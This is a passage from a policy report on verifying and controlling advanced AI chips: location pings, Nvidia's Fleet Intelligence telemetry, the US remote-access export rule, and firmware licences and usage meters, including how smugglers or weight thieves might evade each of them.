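A bigger difficulty is that honest replies vary in how long they take. The server's main processor usually relays messages between the accelerator and the landmark, and the messages also cross the public internet, with small delays at every stage. The verifier has to set the cut-off late enough for most honest replies to pass. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of slack lets an owner hide about 100 km of a chip's true distance.

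One proposal is to put a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that its reply to a ping bypasses the server and the public internet. In simulations, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the cut-off fell from 39.28 milliseconds on ordinary 5G to 2.60 milliseconds on a low-delay version. By the proposal's formula, this reduces the distance a chip could be moved without detection from about 3,900 km to 260 km. But the simulated network had one device and no other traffic, whereas a real data centre might have thousands of chips. The design would also need new chips and a private 5G network at every approved site, so it would not work for chips already in use.

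If someone copied a chip's key, a device near the landmark could answer while the chip worked in a different country, and even perfect timing would not reveal this. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and difficult to remove, although a determined attacker with highly specialised tools might still try. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

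A chip can also be identified by its physical characteristics, or fingerprint, which are harder to copy than a number. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), recognised individual chips this way with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising but far from sufficient, because a regulator would need to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combines a fingerprint with timing for rented chips that give the customer no access to a signing key. This method placed a newer Nvidia B200 within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and an older V100 within 298 km where the nearest suitable landmark was farther away. It gives weaker guarantees than a cryptographic key and works best when the data centre cooperates.

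Most smugglers may not need any of these tricks, because they can leave the chip disconnected from the landmarks. In a typical case that Grunewald described to Transformer, a shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, has them relabelled and shipped to China, and then disappears. The regulator would see a chip that never responded, or that responded for a while and then stopped.

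A chip's failure to answer a ping is useful evidence only if someone knows that the chip should have answered. Brass and Aarne, like the unsigned plan, therefore propose a central registry of chips, their owners and their declared locations. The plan would also require owners to report resales and retired chips, so that fewer of these would be mistaken for smuggling. Even then, a missed response would not show where the chip had gone, and the company might have closed by the time investigators visited the declared address.

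The regulator would also have to avoid treating every missed ping as a violation. Rajaraman and colleagues set their cut-off so that an honest chip fails one check in a thousand, and they would flag a chip only when it had failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If failures were independent, an honest chip would reach that number in only about one in a million sets of 1,000 checks. However, network faults tend to cause several failures in a row, so false alarms would probably be more common than this.

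A ping-based system therefore produces leads that someone still has to act on. Avellar and Grunewald would use pings as the first check and follow up suspicious results with video or on-site inspections. They also warn that the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect it would still be short of resources. Brass and Aarne compare an imperfect location check to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled spammers get past it. This comparison is fair for careless smugglers but less reassuring for a well-funded group, which needs to succeed only once to bring in thousands of chips.

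### Whether the checks create new security holes

Critics also worry that a tracking system would expose honest owners to attack. Dalton, writing for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that it would give attackers two new targets. One is the chip's trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area designed to keep data safe even from the computer's own operating system. Dalton argues that adding a network path to this area would "invalidate the purpose of the TEE altogether". The other is the landmark network, which would connect to every tracked chip and which attackers could overload or manipulate.

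His first argument is overstated. Attestation already involves signing messages for outsiders, and a location check needs the same kind of reply. In the unsigned plan, the server's main processor only relays messages that the accelerator has signed, and the landmark does not need access to any data on the chip. Software experts told Reuters that location checks are possible without compromising a chip's security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

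New firmware code can contain mistakes, and a mistake in the signing code would affect every chip that received the update. According to Dalton, CSET considered three places for the signing function. Ordinary software would be the cheapest and least secure. New hardware would be the most secure but could not help with chips already sold. CSET chose firmware as a compromise. Dalton's criticism that firmware is merely the least bad option is reasonable, but it supports making the update small and having it independently tested more than it supports having no location checks at all.

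The landmark network is the more serious concern. Brass and Aarne acknowledged that an attacker who took over enough landmarks could falsify locations, and that landmarks inside or near a hostile country would be the easiest to reach. Some methods, such as that of Sheng and colleagues, can tolerate some compromised servers, and spreading the landmarks among several providers would make them harder to overload. But a denser network improves accuracy near borders while also giving attackers more machines to target.

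A central database would also show where much of the world's AI computing power is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chip could instead measure its own distance from landmarks and report only that it is inside an allowed area. This would protect the owner's privacy, but it would leave more of the calculation to a device in the owner's possession.

These measures may not satisfy foreign buyers. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025, it complained about location tracking as well as remote shutdown, according to a report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. A ping cannot shut down a chip, but a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer may not believe that the firmware does only what the manufacturer promises.

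### What a ping shows about stolen weights

Supporters emphasise that a ping would disclose little. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers, "This would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". That answers the privacy objection well, but it also means the check cannot detect stolen weights. The chip in Singapore would respond in the same 2 milliseconds whether it was training a model, running one its owner had paid for or running one its owner had stolen.

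If the thief was using smuggled chips, missing ping replies might lead investigators to the smugglers, and perhaps through them to the new owner, but would not show which building now held the chips.

Brass and Aarne suggested that if location measurements were accurate enough, a regulator could look for large groups of chips in one place, which might indicate that somebody was training a model. They thought this would be impractical if the error was more than several kilometres. It would also be a poor way to find stolen weights, since a thief could run a modest number of copies without an unusually large cluster, and a large cluster might belong to any ordinary cloud company.

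Another possibility is "region locking", a form of geofencing in which a chip would slow down or stop if nobody could verify its location. This would obstruct a thief with smuggled chips, but not one whose chips were in an approved country.

The unsigned plan explicitly leaves out two cases: foreign adversaries who use cloud services in permitted countries, and chips that a restricted country makes for itself. In the first case, it would help to know who the customer is. Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argues that the United States should rely on better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and stronger monitoring of cloud infrastructure instead of tracking chips. These measures would not identify stolen weights either, but they would give investigators the name of whoever was renting the chips.

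## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the US remote-access rule

By the end of November 2026, more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs were reporting to Nvidia through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that can also estimate which country a chip is in. No other location check operates on that scale. In the same month, the US Commerce Department began to control who may rent large numbers of advanced chips, which is a step towards the customer vetting that Hoefer preferred to tracking. Together, the measures come closer than the Chip Security Act to addressing the case of a thief who rents servers, although the stated purpose of both is to keep chips and computing power from China.

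### What the software collects

Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide explains that the customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server, and that the agent sends its readings to a service Nvidia hosts. The agent is ordinary Linux software. Nvidia says it can read the state of the machine but cannot change it, and has published the source code so that customers can check what the agent sends.

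Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each item that the agent collects. The agent sends a description of the machine once, and again whenever something changes. It also sends measurements continuously.

| Type of data | Examples | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number and unique ID of each GPU, time of last restart | Which chips the owner says are in the server |
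| Network | Host name, private and public internet addresses | Roughly where the server connects to the internet |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, driver and GPU firmware | Whether the machine has unusual or outdated software |
| Activity | How busy the GPU is, how often its tensor cores are active, how much memory is in use | When the chip worked, and how hard |
| Traffic | Bytes moving between GPUs, and between each GPU and the rest of the server | Whether several chips are working on one job |
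| Power | Current draw, total energy since the driver last loaded | Whether the reported activity is plausible |

Tensor cores are the parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. The list has no field for the name of the customer renting the server, the model running on it or the server's geographic coordinates.

### How Nvidia checks identity and location

Nvidia checks the identity of its newest chips by attestation. The agent forwards the GPU's signed measurements to an Nvidia service. The service compares them with reference values Nvidia created when it built the firmware, then returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

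In May 2026, Fleet Intelligence could attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It could monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but not attest it. Nvidia's release notes show that a later version added support for still older chips, such as the A100. Without signed evidence from a chip, Nvidia relies on the serial number that software on the owner's server reports. An owner with full control of the server could try altering that software to report false ones.

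The location check uses signal timing, as the IAPS design does. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported in December 2025 that the software estimates a chip's country partly from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia-operated servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles at best for the accuracy of such methods. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from its neighbour.

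Nvidia's dashboard also groups servers at the same site into "compute zones". According to Nvidia's manual for the agent, *Usage*, the operator can type in the zone's name when enrolling a server and overwrite it later. An auditor should therefore treat a zone name as the owner's declaration, not a verified location.

### Who sees the data, and who can stop it

Nvidia holds the data because it runs the service, and the customer sees the data on a dashboard. When a cloud company rents servers to a tenant, both can set up their own alerts for the same machines. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, audits a company, the company can download an inventory with Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* specifies that each entry includes when the server joined the service and, if it has left, when it was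 removed.

The signature proves that the inventory came from Nvidia's service and that nobody edited it afterwards, but not that the data the agent sent was true.

The owner can switch the agent off with a single command. Another command, "unenroll", deletes the server's credentials and ends all reporting until someone enrols it again. An administrator can also disable individual components or run the agent offline, in which case it writes its measurements to a file. These options have ordinary uses, such as retiring a machine, but an owner can't easily hide that he has stopped a server from reporting. The agent sends a signal that it is running with each batch of data, so the dashboard shows when Nvidia last received data from a server, and the inventory keeps the removal date.

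Nvidia cannot use the service to turn off a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that if Nvidia found smuggled GPUs in China through the service, it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping GPUs healthy and busy. The company did not mention smuggling in the announcement, and it repeated its position that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. The service became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

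In early November, Nvidia was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It now described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

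The announcement gave no start date, and Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not said which generations of chip the requirement covered or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also did not give the total number of its chips in use, so the share that the 100,000 represent is unknown. A single leading AI developer may use that many. The requirement does not cover American cloud companies or businesses that buy chips for their own use.

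Nvidia could enforce the requirement by refusing to sell to companies that don't comply. Export licences may also become a way to enforce it. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to install the tool helped to get shipments approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". If Commerce comes to expect that promise from applicants, a company that switched off the agent would risk losing its licence as well as Nvidia as a supplier.

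Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, writes that Bloomberg's reporters saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began answering questions from Congress about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

On 3 December Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee and told its chairman, Tim Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

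Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. This statement does not rule out sales to customers Nvidia wrongly trusted. Senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

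Fleet Intelligence would help only partly with the smuggling that Huang acknowledged. A smuggler has no reason to install the agent, so at best Nvidia would see a previously enrolled server stop reporting.

### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can rent chips abroad does not need to smuggle them. In 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to US export rules, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even if shipping those chips to China required a licence.

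The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to ensure that companies could not get round the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule controls the chips and leaves the rental itself unlicensed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the conditions. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if three things are true:

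- The chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
- The total computing power provided to such companies is more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".
- The exporter has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

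Total processing performance, Commerce's measure of a chip's speed, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided finding out.

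Several provisions make the rule harder to evade. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several sites if those sites share work as one system. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre later switches to serving Chinese companies above the threshold, the change can require a licence, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original export. Data centres already providing this much computing power had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

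The rule separately requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Rudometkin complained that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

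Nvidia says it is implementing the rule worldwide and working with the industry on compliance, but it does not explain how in its announcement. As a seller, it would at least have to ask data centres whether they serve Chinese-owned companies and on what scale. Nvidia also supports legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. This would be useful because the rule narrows a position that BIS had held for 17 years.

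The new rule also formally abolishes an export-control category for some model weights, which the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created in January 2025. This changes little in practice, because Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. US export controls now cover the chips and some of the people renting them, but have no special category for the weights that a renter loads.

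### A front company in Malaysia

Suppose a front company rents 32 servers, each with eight B200s, from a neocloud in Malaysia. The neocloud imported the 256 chips legally, enrolled them in Fleet Intelligence and keeps them where it said it would. The front company uploads a stolen model as an encrypted file, decrypts it on the servers and runs it. If one copy of the model fits on one server, the company can run 32 copies, each answering many requests at once.

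The chips would pass the location check because they are in Malaysia, and they would pass attestation because their firmware is genuine. An inspector would also find every server in its rack.

The telemetry would contain more information. An analyst would see memory fill up on all 256 chips as the weights loaded and then stay fairly full, tensor core activity rise and fall with demand, and heavy traffic between the chips in each server. The agent also reports how much the tensor cores work with whole numbers, which Nvidia describes as important for tuning "quantized inference workloads", which run models whose weights have been rounded to save memory. From this data, the analyst might well conclude that the tenant was running a large model, not training one. But a legitimate company would produce the same pattern by running its own model or one of the many whose weights anyone may download.

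Telemetry could raise suspicion if it contradicted what the tenant had declared. For example, a front company that claimed to be simulating the weather would be expected to use high-precision arithmetic, which the agent measures separately. A careful thief would avoid this by claiming to run a chatbot. Nvidia has also not said that it will search telemetry for suspicious tenants, and the neocloud has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

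Under the remote-access rule, the outcome depends on who owns the front company and how much it rents. The 256 chips add up to about 9.2 million units, which is below the threshold of 12 million. Even an openly Chinese company could rent them without triggering the licence requirement, unless the neocloud's other Chinese customers pushed the total over the threshold. If the company rented 400 chips, it would exceed the threshold by itself. The neocloud would then have a reason to find out who ultimately owned its tenant, and discovering a Chinese parent could raise an alarm.

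That alarm would depend on the parent's nationality, and the neocloud could miss it if the thief hid the ownership well. If the neocloud made reasonable enquiries and found only a Singaporean businessman, it might lack the knowledge the rule requires. This part of the rule would not cover a criminal group from a country that is not under a US arms embargo, however many chips the group rented.

Of the three, the rule is therefore the most likely to draw attention to the front company, although it would not reveal the theft. It may be most useful after the developer discovers the theft, when investigators could look for tenants who began running large models soon after the weights were stolen and ask the neoclouds for those tenants' ownership records. The list of tenants would probably be long, but shorter than a list of everyone who rents GPUs.

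### Whether the data could serve as a usage meter

Fleet Intelligence already collects most of what a simple usage meter would need. Each chip has a serial number, and the agent regularly reports how busy the chip is. Adding up these reports would give chip-hours. An analyst could also estimate computation by multiplying the chip's top speed by the time its tensor cores were active. For example, 1,000 H100s can together perform almost 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If their tensor cores were active half the time for 30 days, they would perform roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the EU AI Act's training threshold.

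Measuring tensor core activity would work for inference as well as training, because both use the tensor cores. It would give a regulator an estimate of how much work a data centre's chips did, which neither the location check nor the remote-access rule provides.

Whoever runs the server controls the software that supplies the figures. Nvidia says the chip signs its firmware measurements, but the activity figures pass through the agent, which an administrator can stop and might be able to alter. The energy counter also resets whenever someone reloads the driver. This data is good enough to show an owner whether the machines are busy, but it is poor evidence against an owner who wants to hide what the machines are doing. A meter inside the chip would be harder to falsify.

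The Malaysian case is more favourable, because the neocloud is not the thief and so has no reason to lie about its chips. If it manages the servers itself and gives tenants access only to virtual machines, the front company cannot tamper with the agent. But some tenants rent whole servers and have full administrative control, so they could stop the agent. The neocloud would then see only that the server had stopped reporting.

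A regulator could also compare the activity figures with records that neither the tenant nor the agent controls, such as electricity bills. An H100 at full load draws about 700 watts, so 1,000 of them use around 500 megawatt-hours in a month, before counting the rest of the server or the cooling. A bill showing that much use would be hard to reconcile with an operator's report that the chips had been idle.

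## Licences that a chip needs in order to run

Pings, inventories and activity reports can alert investigators to a missing server, but they do not stop it from running. Under offline licensing, a chip would need a valid licence to run, so a smuggled server could no longer run a stolen model once its licence expired. Offline licensing provokes stronger political objections than location checks do.

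### From a signed file to a halted chip

Two papers from early 2024 developed the idea. In January, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a working paper on hardware-enabled governance. As O'Gara and colleagues summarise the paper, licensing needs three components: the licence, a meter that tracks how much the chip has done, and a throttle that restricts the chip when the licence runs out. In April, James Petrie set out a minimal version of licensing for firmware in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

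Petrie's licence is a small file with three entries: the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence itself, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Clock cycles are the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The paper's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100.

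The firmware then works through a loop:

1. When the chip starts, the firmware looks for an unused licence. The licence must name this chip, carry a higher serial number than any the chip has used before, allow a sensible number of cycles and have a genuine signature.
2. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
3. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its serial number, adds the allowance to the meter and runs normally.
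4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The chip's identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the serial number prevents him from using it twice. He can't replace the regulator's public key with his own, because the key is part of the firmware and any change would break the manufacturer's signature. He also can't go back to firmware that lacks the licence check, because the chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept in a counter that only goes up. Someone has to raise that counter, in the factory or when installing the update, and Petrie wanted the chip to attest that this had happened.

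The scheme is called offline because the chip needs no network connection. An owner could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and load the files it sent back. An air-gapped data centre, which cannot answer a ping, could use licences. Petrie suggested that manufacturers might distribute licences from their existing servers, but he would not let them decide who gets one, because a company might worry about bad publicity from refusing a customer.

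### What the meter counts

RAND listed several quantities a meter could track, including elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moving to and from memory. The choice affects whether a licence limits inference as well as training. Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. Clock cycles accumulate in the same way during training and inference. A meter that counted only traffic between chips would mainly limit work spread across many chips, and a stolen model small enough to run on one chip would use almost none of the allowance.

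The throttle raises the same issue. Petrie's chip stops completely, while RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, falls to 1% of its computing performance. At that speed, 800 chips would do the work of eight, which is little use for running a large model. O'Gara and colleagues note that a throttle could also restrict only one capability. A throttle on the links between servers, like the cap on linked chips that they also describe, would do little to stop a thief from running a model on one server.

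### What current chips can already do

Nvidia's product description for one version of the H100 lists protection against reinstalling old firmware. This protection requires some secure permanent memory, so Petrie inferred that the chip has all the features he considered essential. He could not establish how much of the memory was free to record used licences. He estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six.

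Nvidia introduced comparable restrictions in 2021, to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler, because a licence, unlike a mining restriction, doesn't have to detect a particular kind of work.

The other common precedent, Intel On Demand, now looks less encouraging. It charged customers to activate circuits already inside processors they had bought, and they objected that they were paying twice. Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* that Intel had archived the project's public code in November 2025, and took this as a sign that the company had dropped it. Intel showed that a large manufacturer could sell licensed hardware, but its customers' grievance was much milder than one they might have if losing a licence could disable the whole chip.

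The meter is a weak point on existing hardware. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access, power and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. An attacker might also interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signals, or disable the mechanism that halts the chip. As a partial solution, Petrie proposed comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if their readings differed.

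He accepted that firmware alone would not withstand every physical attack, and relied on the difficulty of repeating an attack across thousands of chips. That is a better defence against someone assembling a training cluster than against someone who wants to run a model from stolen weights. Suppose a laboratory needed a day to defeat the licence on each chip. It would take 27 years to unlock 10,000 chips for training, but only eight days to unlock the eight in one server, which might be enough to run a copy of the model.

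New hardware could make the attack harder. In a later Petrie design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each check licences independently and control some essential circuit. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one central check. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An update can't add these blocks to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed built-in off-switches as needing research and development. He also cites an estimate that it would take another four years after development for enough chips to carry such mechanisms.

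A cheaper option is to make tampering visible. CNAS (2024) recommended starting with chips on which any tampering would leave a permanent mark, and working towards chips that resist tampering. Visible marks would deter an approved data centre's operator, who expects inspections, but not a smuggler whose servers inspectors will never see.

### A server that goes missing on day 3

Suppose a regulator issues 30-day licences and thieves take a server from its approved owner on day 3. The owner reports the theft, and the regulator refuses to renew the licence. The server can run for up to 27 more days. Everything on it then stops on day 30, including any stolen model the thieves have loaded, even if the regulator doesn't know about the model.

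The outcome is worse if the owner is complicit. A shell company that has sent its servers to China can keep applying for licences as if it still had them, and forward the files. The chips stop only at the first expiry after the regulator discovers the fraud. If the regulator finds out on day 40, it has already renewed the licence on day 30, so the server runs until day 60, 57 days after it disappeared. Licensing therefore depends on some other check, such as a ping or an inspection, to identify the chips whose licences should not be renewed. It also lets the regulator stop chips that fail those checks, which the checks alone cannot do.

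Petrie's minimal design would sometimes stop a stolen chip sooner than the example suggests. It keeps the running allowance in memory that is erased when the chip powers down, so unplugging a server to move it would cancel the remaining 27 days. The thieves would need an unused licence to start it again. Honest owners would also lose their remaining allowance at every shutdown, and Petrie suggested storing several licences on a chip to avoid interruptions. A smuggler could then build up a supply before moving the server. The regulator could limit this by issuing more licences only after receiving signed proof that the chip had used its old ones.

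If licences are measured in clock cycles rather than calendar days, a chip uses none of its allowance while it is being shipped, so any unused licences stored on it would still be valid when it arrived.

Shorter licences give a thief less time to use the chip, but they use up the chip's permanent memory faster. Petrie suggested recording used licences in the microscopic fuses that already hold a chip's permanent settings, and guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of bits to spare. The table assumes 100 spare bits, one bit per licence, continuous running and no stored licences. It also assumes that the regulator learns of the diversion before the next renewal.

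| Licence length | Longest use after diversion | Average if the moment of diversion is random | Time until the spare bits run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | About 8 years |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | Just under 2 years |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 100 days |

On these assumptions, daily licences would not be practical on existing chips. Petrie proposed avoiding the memory limit by having the chip generate a new random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip then needs no record of past licences, but it can't restart without the regulator's signature.

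The main drawback for honest users is that their chips depend on the issuer to keep renewing licences. If licences last 30 days, an owner who renews a week early can tolerate a week's failure at the issuer, but if they last one day, a failure over a weekend could stop every chip in the system. Companies that provide inference would suffer more than those that train models, because a training run can resume from its last saved state, while a hospital or a bank using a model would lose the service.

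### Approved owners and stolen models

A licence shows that a regulator has approved the chip's owner. It contains nothing about which model the chip is running. Petrie's application form could ask for the purpose of the computing, but the chip would not check the answer. (Licences for particular models are a separate proposal, with different technical requirements.)

The front company in Malaysia would therefore be safe as long as nobody suspected it. The neocloud that owns the 256 chips is a legitimate business and would renew its licences every month, so its tenant could keep running the stolen model. A criminal group that bought its own chips in a permitted country could do the same if it passed the regulator's background check.

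If the developer discovered the theft and investigators traced the model to the neocloud, the regulator could refuse further licences until the neocloud evicted its tenant. An ordinary court order or a call to the neocloud might achieve this sooner, so the licence would matter most where the neocloud was uncooperative or the local courts were slow.

Petrie also suggested that regulators could delay licences more broadly if someone detected very dangerous capabilities in a leading model. This could in principle stop stolen copies that nobody had located, but it would also stop everyone else's chips, and it would work slowly. If 30-day licences expired evenly through the month, only about 3% of chips would stop each day, and half would still be running after 15 days. A government would accept this disruption only if it considered the stolen model extremely dangerous.

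### Whether a licence is a kill switch

An offline licence file can only add running time, and Petrie's firmware would reject a negative allowance. The issuer can stop a chip by withholding the next file, but there is no shutdown command for a hacker to send. Nvidia's August 2025 warning about hackers therefore does not fully apply to offline licences.

A hacker who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to smugglers. If he could also load files onto somebody else's servers, he could install a forged licence with an enormous serial number. Petrie's numbering scheme would then make the chip reject every genuine licence that followed, because its number would be lower. A hacker might also disable the issuer's systems until licences expired. A mistake in the firmware could halt honest owners' chips even without an attack.

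Petrie proposed requiring more than one regulator to sign each licence, having independent researchers attack the design before its release, and offering bounties to people who privately disclose flaws. These protections would reduce the danger that Nvidia describes, but a licensing system would still give many separate data centres a common point of failure that they don't have now.

Nvidia's comparison of chip licensing with the Clipper chip is only partly apt, because a licence issuer doesn't need access to a customer's messages, data or model. But both require users to trust a central authority and a security design that they can't remove. Clipper was never widely used, but a flaw in licensing firmware might be discovered after millions of chips already depend on it.

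The strongest part of Nvidia's case may be commercial. When China questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, the company could deny that the chip had a backdoor. If its chips needed licences from Washington, Nvidia would have to admit that the US government could let those licences expire. The published design alone would give foreign customers reason to worry.

Petrie replies that owners would probably prefer occasional paperwork to a system that gave regulators remote access to their chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours firmware that limits a chip's functions if it moves to an unauthorised area, concedes that such measures "are not intended to achieve perfect security". It claims that they would reduce the number of working smuggled chips and make stolen hardware less useful over time. This is a reasonable standard for export controls, but a thief with stolen weights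 may need only a few working servers to run the model.

Licences could also lead to more trade. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips that had them from new export restrictions. Petrie thought manufacturers might adopt licensing if it let them sell to customers they would otherwise have to refuse. But these customers, especially those in China, also have the most reason to reject licences from an American issuer.

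Licences might be more acceptable abroad if several governments shared control of them. If three governments all had to sign each licence, any one of them could stop a chip by refusing. If two of the three signatures were enough, no single government could stop a chip or keep one running. Petrie suggested a rule of this kind to protect against a leaked key, giving two-thirds as an example. It would also spread political power. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

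O'Gara and colleagues are sympathetic to these mechanisms but share some of the unease. They warn that a regulator with too much information and too much power to restrict chips could hinder legitimate business or infringe personal freedom. They would require licences only where the risks justify it, such as for exports to countries where theft or diversion is likely. This limited scheme would be easier to defend than a licence for every chip in the world, but a thief could avoid it by using chips from somewhere it doesn't cover.

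### Foster's planned bill

The Chip Security Act neither requires nor forbids licences of this kind, but a bill Foster plans for the new year would make them compulsory for advanced GPUs. He described the bill to MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

The idea was already part of policy discussions. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025*, an account of a conference, lists hardware-enforced licences with periodic renewal among proposals that also include location verification.

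Foster originally aimed to stop unlicensed chips from booting. If the bill instead required a check only when a chip joined a network, a thief could avoid it by keeping the server offline, which the thief might want to do anyway. Petrie's counter would still run out on an offline server because it is inside the chip. The bill would also have to settle whether licences expire, who issues them and whether owners of existing chips must install new firmware. If it covered chips inside the United States, it would apply to servers that the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act leaves out.

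Foster's plan is separate from the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026. That bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A developer can do this on servers it controls, but not on other machines to which a thief has copied the weights. If the chips in those machines needed a licence to run, withholding it could still stop them.

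Nvidia opposes kill switches but might still comply with a licensing law. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the government sets policy and that "NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully".

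## Usage meters and checks on the type of workload

The meter in an offline licence determines when a chip has to stop. A regulator could also use a meter just to learn how much a chip has computed. Legal thresholds based on training FLOP need such a count. The same meter would count inference, but someone with stolen weights could run the model for years before the count reached a threshold set for training.

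### What a chip can count

Hours are the simplest to count of the quantities RAND listed for licence meters, but an hour in which the chip mostly waits for data counts as much as a busy one. Arithmetic operations are a closer measure of the work, although the meter also has to record the number format, which affects how many operations a chip can perform per second. Nvidia's A100, for example, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers.

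These counts are useful to a regulator only if the chip's owner cannot change them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, set out what that would take:

- The monitoring software must read the true values from the chip, with no opportunity for the owner to substitute others.
- The chip must sign each report and include a fresh number in it. Otherwise the owner could resend an old report from a day when the chip was doing permitted work.
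- The system must check the monitoring software when it starts, so that the owner cannot install a version that labels everything as harmless.

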